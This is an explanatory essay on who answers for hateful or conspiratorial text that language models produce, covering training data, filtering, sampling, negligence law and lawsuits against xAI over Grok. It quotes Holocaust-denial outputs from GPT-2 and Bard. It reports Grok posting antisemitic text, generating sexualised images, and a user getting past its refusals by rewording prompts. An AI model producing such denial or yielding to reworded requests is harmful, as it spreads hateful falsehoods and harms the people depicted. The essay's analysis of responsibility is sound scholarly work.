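# Who answers for hateful or conspiratorial text that a language model learned from its training data

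## How a model learns such text, and who has a hand in it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its makers train it on an enormous collection of text, the training corpus, most of which usually comes from the web. Some of what people put on the web is hateful or conspiratorial, and the model reproduces some of it. In *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021) prompted GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, with only the words "The Holocaust is". The model sometimes continued with Holocaust denial. One continuation calls the Holocaust "a lie" and denies that Jews were victims of the Nazis.

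The model generated that sentence, and neither OpenAI's staff nor the researchers who typed the opening words wrote it. The researchers had no access to the training corpus, so they could not check whether anyone had written exactly that sentence before. But people had certainly written similar things on the web, and many decisions affected how the model learned from those pages and what it produced.

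### From a web page to a screen

If a web forum has a page of Holocaust denial, for example, someone chose to write it and the forum's owner chose to leave it up. The owner can also influence whether the page is copied, by posting a notice asking crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) to keep out.

Many developers get their web text from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion every month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed the director and the main crawl engineer about how pages get in. Software scores each web domain by how many links lead to it, directly or through other domains, and takes more pages from domains with higher scores. The denial page's chances of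 being included therefore depend on how well connected the forum is. The staff fight spam but deliberately leave hate speech in. The director reasoned that a researcher measuring hate speech in some country needs it to be there, so sorting the content is "up to the downstream user". That makes sense for an archive, but it leaves whoever uses the data to decide whether to keep the denial page.

OpenAI thought Common Crawl's quality was unreliable. For GPT-2, it instead collected the pages linked in Reddit posts that had scored three or more by December 2017, as OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* describes. Radford, Wu and colleagues, who built GPT-2, named the result WebText. Reddit's voters had therefore picked most of a training corpus without knowing it. Baack criticizes votes as a measure of quality because Reddit's toxic communities vote too.

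Next, the builder of the dataset decides what to remove. Common tools are lists of forbidden words, programs that remove duplicates, and classifiers that keep pages resembling an approved sample, and each misses things. C4, which Google's parent company made by filtering Common Crawl, relied on a word list aimed mainly at pornography. The list let other harmful material through and removed harmless pages from LGBTQ communities. Conspiracy theories are even harder to catch this way. Levy and colleagues point out that such theories have no vocabulary of their own, so a word list that stops a slur may well pass a calmly written essay of denial.

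The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models, which provides an unusually full public record of such choices. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that a first round of filtering shrank their pool of web text by 84.6%, and that removing duplicates then cut it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. They sorted the remainder into 24 topics, including "Politics", and 20 grades of quality, and trained many small models to find which mix of topics gave the best test results. Within a topic, they could discard the lowest grades and repeat the highest up to seven times. The grades come from a classifier whose examples of good text were mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, so it rewards a certain style of writing rather than truth, and a fluent page of denial could in principle score well.

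The developer, the organisation that trains the model, then runs pretraining, in which the model learns to predict how text in the corpus continues. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given even when the user wants something else. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows a base model that was asked to list three causes of World War I and produced what looks like a page from a homework-help site, with user numbers and timestamps. GPT-2 is also a base model, which is partly why three words were enough to make it produce denial.

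Today's chatbots go through a further stage called post-training. The developer sets its goals, but other people do much of the work. Contractors write sample answers for the model to imitate, and raters compare the model's answers so that further training can push it towards the kind they prefer. Models learn to refuse some requests largely at this stage. Post-training can matter more than size. According to lecture slides from UT Austin's *How models are made*, raters preferred a post-trained model to GPT-3, which was about 130 times larger.

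Those two stages change the model itself, while later steps affect only individual answers. Many of these later steps are up to the deployer, the organisation that offers the model to the public (often also its developer). The deployer writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It also decides whether the model can search the web while answering, and it may run filters that block questions or answers. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* explains that Grok, the chatbot of xAI (which has since taken the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI), has access to live posts on the social network X. With live search, a post from this morning can shape an answer even though it was never in the training corpus. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a system-prompt line in which xAI tried to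 address one version of this problem by telling the model that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's own identity.

The user comes near the end of the process. They might ask for Holocaust denial outright, ask an innocent question, or merely supply an opening that favors one kind of continuation. Even "The Holocaust is" may do this slightly, since a history book would more naturally begin with "was". Someone may then paste the answer into a forum, or a platform may display it to millions. The text is then on a web page again, and a later crawl may pick it up.

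### Why common text comes back

Pretraining works by repeated correction. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. To write, the finished model gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random in line with them, adds it to the text and starts over. Temperature is a setting in the middle of this. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

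$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three possible continuations have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent when the temperature, $T$, is 1. At $T = 0.5$, the probabilities are 78, 20 and 2 per cent. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely continuation approaches 100 per cent. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model favour whatever most often followed similar words in the corpus. In Levy and colleagues' tests, lower temperatures generally produced more conspiracy theories.

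A model produces a given sentence only if it draws every token in it, so the sentence's probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If each of ten tokens has a 50 per cent chance, the model will produce the whole sequence about once in a thousand tries. At 90 per cent each, it will do so about once in three. When the training corpus repeats a passage many times, the passage's token probabilities move towards the higher figure.

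In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how repetition in the training data affects verbatim reproduction. They gave base models the first 50 tokens of documents from their own corpora and checked whether the models produced the next 50. A small open model called Comma did so in 0.9% of tries when the passage occurred once in the corpus, and in 48.5% when it occurred ten times or more. Reproduction also rose with repetition in the larger Olmo 3, but only from 0.2% to 2.8%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, especially since only 26 passages were in Comma's most repeated group.

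### Copied, absorbed or made up

Levy and colleagues sort conspiratorial output into three kinds. Memorised text exactly matches a passage in the training corpus. Generalised text matches no passage but follows ideas in the corpus. Hallucinated text is false and does not repeat any existing theory about its subject.

Only memorised text can be traced to a particular passage in the training data. If a thousand pages each argue in their own words that the Holocaust was a hoax, a model can pick up the claim and the tone from them and produce a sentence that appears in none of them. *FictionalQA* (2025), a study of how models acquire facts, notes that they very often learn a fact or a style without memorising any document that contains it. Searching the corpus for the output would then find nothing, even though the model learned the idea from the corpus. Hallucinated text doesn't come from a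 shared idea in the corpus either, so a search for one would also fail.

Even an exact match doesn't prove that a model memorised the text, because stock phrases are predictable and a model can produce one by itself. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, had a model complete Wikipedia passages and found that it reproduced ten-token endings from outside its corpus about 24% as often as endings from inside it. Longer matches are better evidence, but they are rare in ordinary use. When Barmina and colleagues prompted base models with everyday sentences, between 0.4% and 0.9% of the outputs contained a match of 50 tokens or more. Their software does not detect paraphrase, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much of the rest was generalised. Nobody can tell from this evidence whether the GPT-2 sentence was memorised or generalised.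 Levy and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two without the corpus, and counted them together.

### Stating a theory and describing it

A model can write about Holocaust denial without anyone having to answer for the output. Levy and colleagues define a conspiracy theory as a belief that someone is hiding the true account of an event from the public, where a more probable explanation exists. Denial fits this definition, and it is also hateful because it makes the victims out to be liars. But a model that could not describe denial would be of little use to a teacher, or to anyone trying to argue a relative out of it.

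So the researchers distinguished affirming a theory from mentioning it. They counted "The Earth is flat" as affirming the theory, but not a sentence that called the flat Earth a conspiracy theory. The distinction is less clear in fiction. Levy and colleagues imagine a story-writing program that works denial into its plot, and a reader might take the denial as a character's lie or as news. Still, people who ask who is responsible mostly have affirmation in mind.

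### Four questions in one

People who ask who is responsible for such text may mean different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate several senses of "responsible". The senses that matter for a model's output raise four questions: who caused it, who is to blame for it, who has to explain it and put it right, and who is liable.

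Porter and colleagues count an actor as a cause if its contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. One denial page among thousands can pass that test, even if GPT-2 would have produced the same sentence without that page. A Reddit vote, an engineer's choice of filter and the researchers' three words can pass it too.

To be blamed, an actor must also have had a real choice, been able to foresee the result, and fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. Levy and colleagues freely chose to prompt GPT-2 and were looking for conspiracy theories, but it would be odd to blame them, because they were testing for a hazard in order to warn about it.

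Porter and colleagues consider it reasonable to ask people to explain any result they freely brought about and could have foreseen, whether or not they did wrong. Responsibility for repair depends more on what each party can change. The forum author can delete the page, but that doesn't change a model already trained on it. The developer can retrain the model, and the deployer can rewrite the system prompt or switch the product off.

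Liability is the legal question of who must pay, stop or face punishment. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible for harm they did nothing to cause, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrongdoing.

Being answerable for an output means owing an explanation of it and, if one did wrong, taking the blame or making amends. This is broader than liability, and it excludes the model. Porter and colleagues hold that a model cannot bear moral responsibility, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and that it cannot be liable, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person.

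That leaves the people and organisations along the way, and there are four main views on which of them answers for the text. The first is that the company does, because it chose the corpus, the training and the product. *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, takes this view. The second is that the user does, at least when the user set out to get such text or decided to publish it, since a model continues what people give it. The third, which Baack applies to Common Crawl and the developers who use its data, is that responsibility is shared and each party answers for its own part. The fourth is that no one is fully responsible, because nobody along the way wrote the sentence, intended it or could have predicted it.

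## The case that the company answers

People who hold the company answerable point out that it made many of the decisions. OpenAI chose to rely on Reddit links for GPT-2, for example, and a company that trains a model on Common Crawl usually has to filter out the hate speech itself. The company also decides how much to test the model before release, earns the money from it, and is the only one that can retrain or withdraw it. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should make these companies responsible.

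### Collecting more than anyone can document

Training corpora grew quickly around 2020. Google's 2019 model BERT learned from 16 gigabytes of text, and its 2021 model Switch-C learned from 745. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that builders were accumulating "documentation debt", meaning that nobody had recorded what was in these corpora while building them, and they were now too large to document afterwards. The paper recommends that builders budget for documentation at the planning stage and collect only as much text as they can document within that budget. The documentation should explain why and how the builder selected the text, and who might suffer if the model goes wrong.

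Bender and colleagues argue that without a record of the training data, people harmed by a model have no recourse, because nobody can work out what it learned from. They cite a study of GPT-2's training data that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned subreddits. A company that holds the corpus can run that kind of count before training a model.

Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word patterns from its training data according to probabilities, without meaning anything by them. Readers still assume that fluent text comes from someone who means it and can answer for it. Bender and colleagues warn that such text can enter conversations "without any person or entity being accountable for it". If the model means nothing by its sentences, only people can answer for them, and the organisation that made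 the model available to readers is the obvious candidate.

Taken literally, the budget rule would end training on the open web. One reader spending a minute on each of the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's cleaned pool would need about 80,000 working years. But a builder can document sources and filters without reading every page, as the Allen Institute did, so requiring a record seems more reasonable than requiring a small corpus. Experiments on filtering can test whether a better-chosen corpus would have kept the hateful text out of the output.

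### Testing, control and profit

A company can learn a good deal about what its model will write before releasing it to the public. Developers do this by red teaming, in which testers try to get the model to produce harmful text. For its 2023 report *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave Google's chatbot Bard 100 prompts asking for false and harmful narratives. Bard produced them 78 times without adding anything to correct the falsehood, and one answer included "The Holocaust never happened." The result doesn't show how often Bard wrote such text when users didn't ask for it, and Google has long since replaced Bard. Still, if a campaign group could find the problem with 100 prompts, so could Google. The Center blames "a failure to curate" and argues that executives would take safety more seriously if they were legally responsible for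 the harm.

A company can also learn from testing how often its chatbot produces hateful or conspiratorial text, which a single user has no way of knowing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot affirms Holocaust denial in one answer per million and gives 50 million answers a day. The company can expect about 50 such answers every day, even though most users will never see one.

The argument from control has an economic version, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from the legal economist Steven Shavell. It holds that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the least cost. A user can't inspect the corpus, and checking every answer is tedious, whereas the company can change the model's answers for all users at once. The same principle also limits the argument, because when several parties can each reduce the harm, exempting any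 of them from liability encourages that party to do too little. Control therefore gives the company a large share of the responsibility but doesn't excuse everyone else.

Another reason to hold the company responsible is that it profits from the model. Bender and colleagues observe that the risks and benefits of language technology go to different people. In the invented example, the company earns revenue from all 50 million answers, and the people insulted in the 50 bad ones get none of it. Profit bears more on who should pay for the harm that careful work fails to prevent than on whether anyone was careless, since companies profit from careful work too.

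### Negligence, step by step

Negligence law deals with harm caused by carelessness. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four things a claimant must show: the defendant owed a duty to act as a reasonably prudent person would, it breached that duty, the breach caused the harm, and someone was actually injured. Nearly all of these are difficult to show in a case about hateful text.

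On duty, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers, as experts, probably owe more care than an ordinary user does. They owe it to their customers and perhaps to third parties. But American courts have been wary of imposing such a duty on people who publish information. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, cite a case in which the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia escaped liability although the book showed a deadly mushroom as edible. A developer would say that it is in the same position as that publisher. (Courts also disagree about whose words the output is in the first place.)

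The company could have breached its duty through its choice of training data or its safeguards. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy* gives the example of a developer that fails to take reasonable care to keep other firms' trade secrets out of its training data. By the same reasoning, a claimant could argue that a company should have left out well-known denial forums, or should have trained the model not to affirm what it learned from them.

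Causation has two parts: whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and whether it was foreseeable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught mock jurors both parts in an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* The first part, the but-for test, is stricter than Porter and colleagues' test, under which one denial page among thousands can count as a cause. Under the but-for test, a claim that a company carelessly included one forum in its training data fails if a thousand other pages taught the model the same thing. A claim over missing refusal training has a better chance, because an expert can compare the model's answers with and without that training. But harms are still difficult to trace to particular design choices, especially since companies don't publish everything about how they manage risk (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

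The last step, proving injury, is the hardest. Bender and colleagues say that text of this kind can hurt members of the group it attacks, harden other readers' prejudices, and give extremists an easy source of recruitment material, but a negligence claimant usually has to prove an injury of their own. Henderson and colleagues add that much of the hate speech that testers draw out of models can't be the basis of a lawsuit in the United States, because the First Amendment protects it or negligence law doesn't cover it. A Holocaust survivor who reads a chatbot's denial has a serious grievance but probably no negligence claim in an American court. The company may still owe that person an explanation and a repair, so the moral case for making it answerable is stronger than the legal one.

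### How much care is enough

The best-known test of carelessness comes from the American judge Learned Hand. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York Harbor. Men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines badly. It drifted off, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. The attendant had been away for 21 hours, and nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat if someone aboard had called for help. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of a breakaway ($P$), the size of the resulting loss ($L$) and the burden of adequate precautions ($B$). The owner is careless if

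$$B < P \times L$$

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely. As *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* explains the test, the comparison is therefore with the expected harm that the precaution would have avoided. If it lowers the probability from $P_0$ to $P_1$, skipping it is careless when

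$$B < (P_0 - P_1) \times L$$

Hand's test might apply to a chatbot as follows, with every figure invented. Without further work, there is a 10 per cent chance that the chatbot's Holocaust denial will lead to serious harm in the coming year, and the loss would be $5 million. Testing for denial and training the model not to affirm it would cost $200,000 and lower the chance to 4 per cent. That avoids 0.06 × $5 million, or $300,000, in expected harm, which is more than the work costs, so the company is careless if it skips it. Paying people to vet the entire corpus as well might cost $50 million and lower the chance from 4 to 1 per cent. Hand's test would not require this, because it would avoid only another $150,000 in expected harm.

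The result depends heavily on $L$, and there is no agreed dollar value for the harm of a lie about the Holocaust told to thousands of strangers. If the loss were below about $3.3 million, the company could skip even the $200,000 of testing. It may also matter how many people share the loss. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* proposes comparing people in pairs, starting with whoever would bear the largest burden and whoever faces the largest expected loss. Suppose 30,000 readers share the $300,000 expected loss equally, at $10 each. If one owner would have to pay the $200,000 personally, the owner's burden is far greater than any reader's loss. If the company can pass the cost on to a million subscribers at 20 cents each, the comparison favours the reader.

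Developers sometimes defend themselves by pointing to how useful AI is. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* mentions this defence alongside a version of the formula in which $B$ is the expected benefit of the activity. In Hand's version, $B$ is the burden of the precaution, so the maker of a chatbot worth billions may still have been careless if $200,000 of testing would have left nearly all of that value intact.

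### Paying without fault

After the testing, a 4 per cent chance of a $5 million loss remains, which is $200,000 a year in expected harm. Under a negligence rule the victims bear this harm, because the company took reasonable care. According to *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, the problem with Hand's formula is that a company may impose a reasonable risk on other people and pay nothing.

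Strict liability would make the company pay even if it wasn't at fault. For a product, the claimant must show that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. In the example, the company would still spend $200,000 on testing to save $300,000, and it would still decline to vet the whole corpus. But it would now pay for the remaining harm, so it would have to decide whether the chatbot was still worth selling. The argument from profit is most persuasive here because it doesn't depend on finding a mistake.

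The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). In the United States, Henderson and colleagues reported in 2023 that courts had not applied product liability to pure speech. They oppose strict liability for AI because they fear it could shut down a promising industry. Defects would also be hard to define. Describing Holocaust denial is not a defect, so a court would need to decide how often, and in response to what prompts, a model may affirm it.

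### Which company

So far "the company" has meant several kinds of firm, which control different things. The developer of a base model chooses the corpus. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models. Deployers who adapt a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable, even though the harm happens in their products.

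A firm that fine-tunes a model trains it further on its own, usually much smaller, collection of data. Henderson and colleagues mention a researcher who fine-tuned a model on hate speech from the forum 4chan and set it to post there automatically. The researcher deliberately added the hatred to a fluent model that the original developer had supplied. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the more an outside party changes a system, the more sense it makes to hold that party liable. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a firm that substantially modifies a system classed as high-risk takes on the original provider's duties.

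Deployers often buy the model from someone else, as Microsoft did when it built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. Nguyen and colleagues expect the companies to divide the risk between themselves by contract, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* objects that the person harmed is not a party to that contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* offers a more useful principle, that whoever controls a layer of the system answers for failures in it. Under that principle, calling a customer the system's owner doesn't make the customer responsible for layers it can't control. A deployer that can only write a system prompt would answer for a prompt that invites denial, and the developer would answer for what the model learned in pretraining.

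Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, anyone can run the model, alter it or strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. A lawsuit over images shows how a claimant might respond. In July 2026, plaintiffs suing xAI over sexual images of children added Stability AI, which had published the image generator Stable Diffusion, to their lawsuit. They allege that Stability AI trained version 1.0 on a dataset containing explicit material and released it with protections that later developers could bypass, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). If responsibility depends on control, the publisher answers almost entirely for what it did before release, including its choice of training data.

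### A suit over what xAI trained on

On August 26, 2026, an anonymous woman sued xAI in a federal court in California, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). She alleges that Grok drew on decades-old pictures of her abuse as a child to produce new ones. Earlier suits had faulted xAI for lacking safeguards that its competitors use. Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It* reports that hers is the first to accuse the company of training its models on such material. This suit also concerns images, and no court has yet applied its reasoning to text.

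She says xAI's policy makes public posts on X and anything Grok generates eligible for training, so abusive images that Grok posted could return to the model and shape later ones. Removing them from X would then not end the harm while the model could still produce more. She will have to prove that xAI trained on such material, since being eligible does not mean it was used. In one passage that Gizmodo quotes, her lawyers write "If such material entered training". SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not immediately comment.

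The plaintiff also argues from profit, alleging that xAI designed Grok to produce sexual content to attract users, and that it first responded to public anger by limiting image generation to paying subscribers instead of switching it off. She wants damages under a statute with a minimum of $150,000 per violation, and the destruction of illegal material, including any that xAI could use for training. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the July suit want money and more effective guardrails.

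Only part of this applies to hateful text. Possessing images of child abuse is a crime, so the plaintiff does not need to weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm. An American company may lawfully hold a page of Holocaust denial, and it may have a good reason to, such as teaching a model to recognise denial. But the suit does show how a company could be at fault when it chooses its training material, before anyone uses the model, and why later safeguards might not remove that fault.

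### Objections and replies

The company's most obvious defence is that nobody there intended the text. Negligence doesn't require intent, but some other claims depend on the speaker's state of mind. In American defamation law, someone who makes a false statement about a public figure is liable only if they knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Henderson and colleagues think this could effectively exempt AI companies, a prospect they call "troubling". This rule also rewards ignorance, because a company that studies its model's errors creates evidence of what it knew. Instead of asking about intent, Henderson and colleagues would ask whether the company had followed standard practices for reducing the risk. If it had, it would be safe from liability.

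Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 Americans descriptions of accidents involving generative AI, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot bear legal fault and had them divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The accidents included a faked kidnapping and a data loss, but none involved hateful text, so jurors might assign blame differently in cases that do. As a partial remedy, Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting a victim collect the full award from any party that deployed or used the AI without reasonable care. For example, a victim who loses $100,000 might be 1% at fault, the company 1%, and a user with no money 98%. The victim could then recover $99,000 from the company.

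Companies can also say that they couldn't have foreseen the output. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) partly supports them, since many uses of a general-purpose model are "hard, if not impossible, to foresee". No one could have predicted the exact sentence about the Holocaust that GPT-2 produced, but it was much easier to discover that GPT-2 would sometimes produce denial, as Levy and colleagues did with three words. Bender and colleagues recommend a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its product has failed and works backwards to the causes. A company that never tried one has a weak case for claiming surprise. American law is unsettled on this point. Henderson and colleagues think a company may be liable if it knows its model keeps repeating a particular falsehood, but knowing that the model is sometimes wrong may not be enough.

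The company also can't always escape responsibility by blaming a user who tricked the model. Hand expected the barge owner to allow for other people's haste in a busy harbour. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would let a developer argue that a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to defeat the safeguards, broke the chain of causation only if the jailbreak was sophisticated. Otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and then defend itself by arguing that they were easy to get past.

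The worry about lawful speech is harder to answer. Henderson and colleagues warn that if a company can't tell in advance what its model will say about someone, the safest product is one that says only pleasant things or nothing at all. They mention students who need a tutor on difficult historical truths. A chatbot that refused every question about the Holocaust would reduce its maker's legal risk, but it would also suit deniers.

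Part of the reply is to make companies liable only for text that affirms a hateful claim, not for text that describes one. The Hand formula can also count lost answers as a burden. If the $200,000 of refusal training in the earlier example also blocked $150,000 worth of good history lessons, its burden would be $350,000. That is more than the $300,000 in harm it avoids, so the company would no longer be careless for rejecting it, and should look for a narrower precaution. Unfortunately, people sue over bad answers and very rarely over refusals, which gives a cautious company a reason to refuse even when the formula doesn't require it. This seems to be the most serious practical objection to making companies liable.

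Small developers complain instead that only large firms can afford the testing, the lawyers and the occasional award of damages. Strict liability would burden them most. A negligence rule would burden them less, because a model with few users does less expected harm and so requires less expensive precautions. With a published list of standard practices, a small firm would at least know what it has to do. This helps less if the firm publishes open weights, because other companies may then run its model for millions of people, and the harm can be far larger than the original developer could pay for.

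## The case that the user answers

People use the same chatbot to draft wedding speeches, tax letters and Holocaust denial, and it produces none of these until someone types a message. Those who hold the user answerable might compare the model to a printing press, because the maker supplies a general tool and the customer decides what to print with it. The user is also often the only one who knows what the text is for. A company that receives a request for a denier's speech can't easily tell whether the user is writing a novel, preparing a lesson or writing a propaganda leaflet.

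A malicious user also fits Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame better than anyone else involved. Such a user freely chose to ask, could foresee the answer because they had asked for it, and meant to do wrong with it. The company foresaw at most that some users would try. Holding these users responsible would ease the worry that companies afraid of lawsuits will make their models refuse history students along with deniers. In Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, Mike Masnick repeats a long-held view that users, rather than platforms, should be liable for what users do.

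Elon Musk, who founded xAI, took this position in January 2026, when people were using Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent. According to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (2026), Musk wrote that Grok refuses illegal requests and acts only on users' prompts, and that anyone who used it to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. American companies can also base the argument on Section 230, the US rule that stops courts from treating an online service as the speaker of information that someone else provided.

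### Two lawsuits over images

xAI has made the argument in two court cases, both of which concern images. On July 14, 2026, it sued one of its own users in a federal court in Texas, as Brittain reported in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’* (2026). Police had already arrested the man, who is from South Carolina, on charges of sexually exploiting minors, and xAI alleges that he made sexual images of children with Grok. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) quotes xAI's description of Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control". xAI alleges that the man opened accounts under false identities and kept rewording his prompts when Grok refused, so it blames his persistence and not Grok's design.

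The suit is based on xAI's terms of service, which forbid users to sexualise children. The terms also include an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover the company's costs if someone sues it over the output. xAI wants the man to pay for any claims his victims bring against it. It is also seeking damages and a permanent court order (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Reporters had received no response from him in July, and no ruling has been reported since.

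Masnick objects that xAI's complaint leaves out the company's own part in building and promoting the tool. Musk had publicly joined the trend of using Grok to put people in bikinis. It is also doubtful that Grok is "neutral". Unlike a printing press, Grok can refuse requests, and by xAI's own account it repeatedly refused this user's, so xAI had already set some limits on its use.

This sort of use wasn't rare, either. Deepfake Watch reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok generated in 11 days around New Year (roughly 65%) were sexualised. The Center extrapolated from a sample of 20,000, and a sexualised image isn't necessarily illegal. Still, if most of the images a feature produces are sexualised, it is hard to blame a few bad users.

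In the other case, Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, is suing xAI for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. She filed the claim at the High Court in London on June 3, 2026. She says that users had Grok make images of her in a bikini and a video of someone drugging her with chloroform before a sexual assault. People then shared the images on X and used them to make more. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, calls the case the first high-profile British test of whether a developer is directly liable for what its tool generates.

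xAI denied liability in a written defence dated October 29, which became news in November. Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) quotes its argument that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". xAI adds that it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. Sensible viewers would recognise the others as AI-made fiction, it argues, so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

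Asato replies that xAI's position is inconsistent. She says the company admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add its own graphic details, and published the results from an account it controls. If xAI did rewrite the requests, its argument about prompts is much weaker, because the users wrote only part of the instructions that Grok followed. She wants a court order for permanent technical safeguards, and xAI says she isn't entitled to one. The court has not yet decided the claim.

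The argument about prompts also applies to text, but its strength depends on what the user typed. Someone who asks for a fake picture of a particular woman has chosen the victim, while someone who types three words about the Holocaust has supplied very little. The defence that viewers will recognise a fake is weaker for text, because a false sentence about history looks much like a true one.

### How much the user contributed

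Users contribute most when they deliberately get around a model's safeguards. They know the model refuses what they want, and they disguise the request until it complies. Most of the blame for the output is then theirs, and the company answers mainly for whether its safeguards were reasonably hard to defeat. Tech Brew compares xAI's suit with one that Microsoft filed in 2024, accusing a group of stealing access keys and hacking an image generator. There is no evidence that the South Carolina man hacked Grok. If rewording his requests was enough to get past its safeguards, xAI has more to explain, though he would be no less guilty.

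A user who explicitly asks for a leaflet denying the Holocaust, in order to hand it out, is responsible for wanting one. But a novelist who needs a denier's speech, or a teacher who wants a sample for pupils to take apart, may make nearly the same explicit request and do nothing wrong. The user's share of responsibility therefore depends on their purpose. The company keeps a larger share when the request is explicit than when the user disguises it, because it can train a model to recognise explicit requests.

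Leading questions are harder to judge. "Why do historians hide the truth about the Holocaust?" assumes a conspiracy, and a model that follows the user's lead may agree. Some people who ask this are deniers looking for material, but others have watched a video and want to know whether it is right. The second group hasn't asked for a falsehood and badly needs a correction, so the company is still mostly responsible for a bad answer. Musk himself called Grok too compliant after it posted antisemitic text in July 2025, which criticizes the model as well as its users.

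Those posts prompted the Stanford law professor Nate Persily to ask whether users had prodded Grok into them or whether its instructions had been flawed all along. Tricking a model, Persily says in The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), is "less interesting unless it’s indicative of how the model is normally performing". Some simple arithmetic makes the comparison more exact. Let $p_0$ be the probability that an ordinary question on the subject produces hateful text, and let $p_1$ be the higher probability that a particular prompt does. The fraction of the hateful answers that the wording of the prompt accounts for is

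$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose a model answers a leading question with denial half the time. If it answers an ordinary question that way once in a million tries, the leading wording accounts for almost all of the denial. If it answers an ordinary question that way one time in five, the leading wording accounts for only 60 per cent, and the rest would have appeared anyway.

Even if a user's leading question accounts for nearly 100 per cent of a chatbot's denial, the company may still be responsible. If a rival's chatbot never answers the same question with denial, the first company's choices also account for all of the denial.

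### A user who asked for nothing hateful

Suppose a thirteen-year-old asks a chatbot for the date Auschwitz was liberated and gets Holocaust denial in reply. The child only wanted to learn a date, and nothing in the wording of the question explains the denial.

The company could reply that it had warned the user. xAI's current terms, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), warn that output may be offensive. They count prompts and output together as "User Content" and make the user responsible for both. Thirteen-year-olds may use Grok with a parent's permission, and the parent then becomes responsible for all use of it. Read literally, the terms would have the family pay xAI's legal costs if somebody sued over the Auschwitz answer. (A section for Europe sets the indemnity aside, at least in part.)

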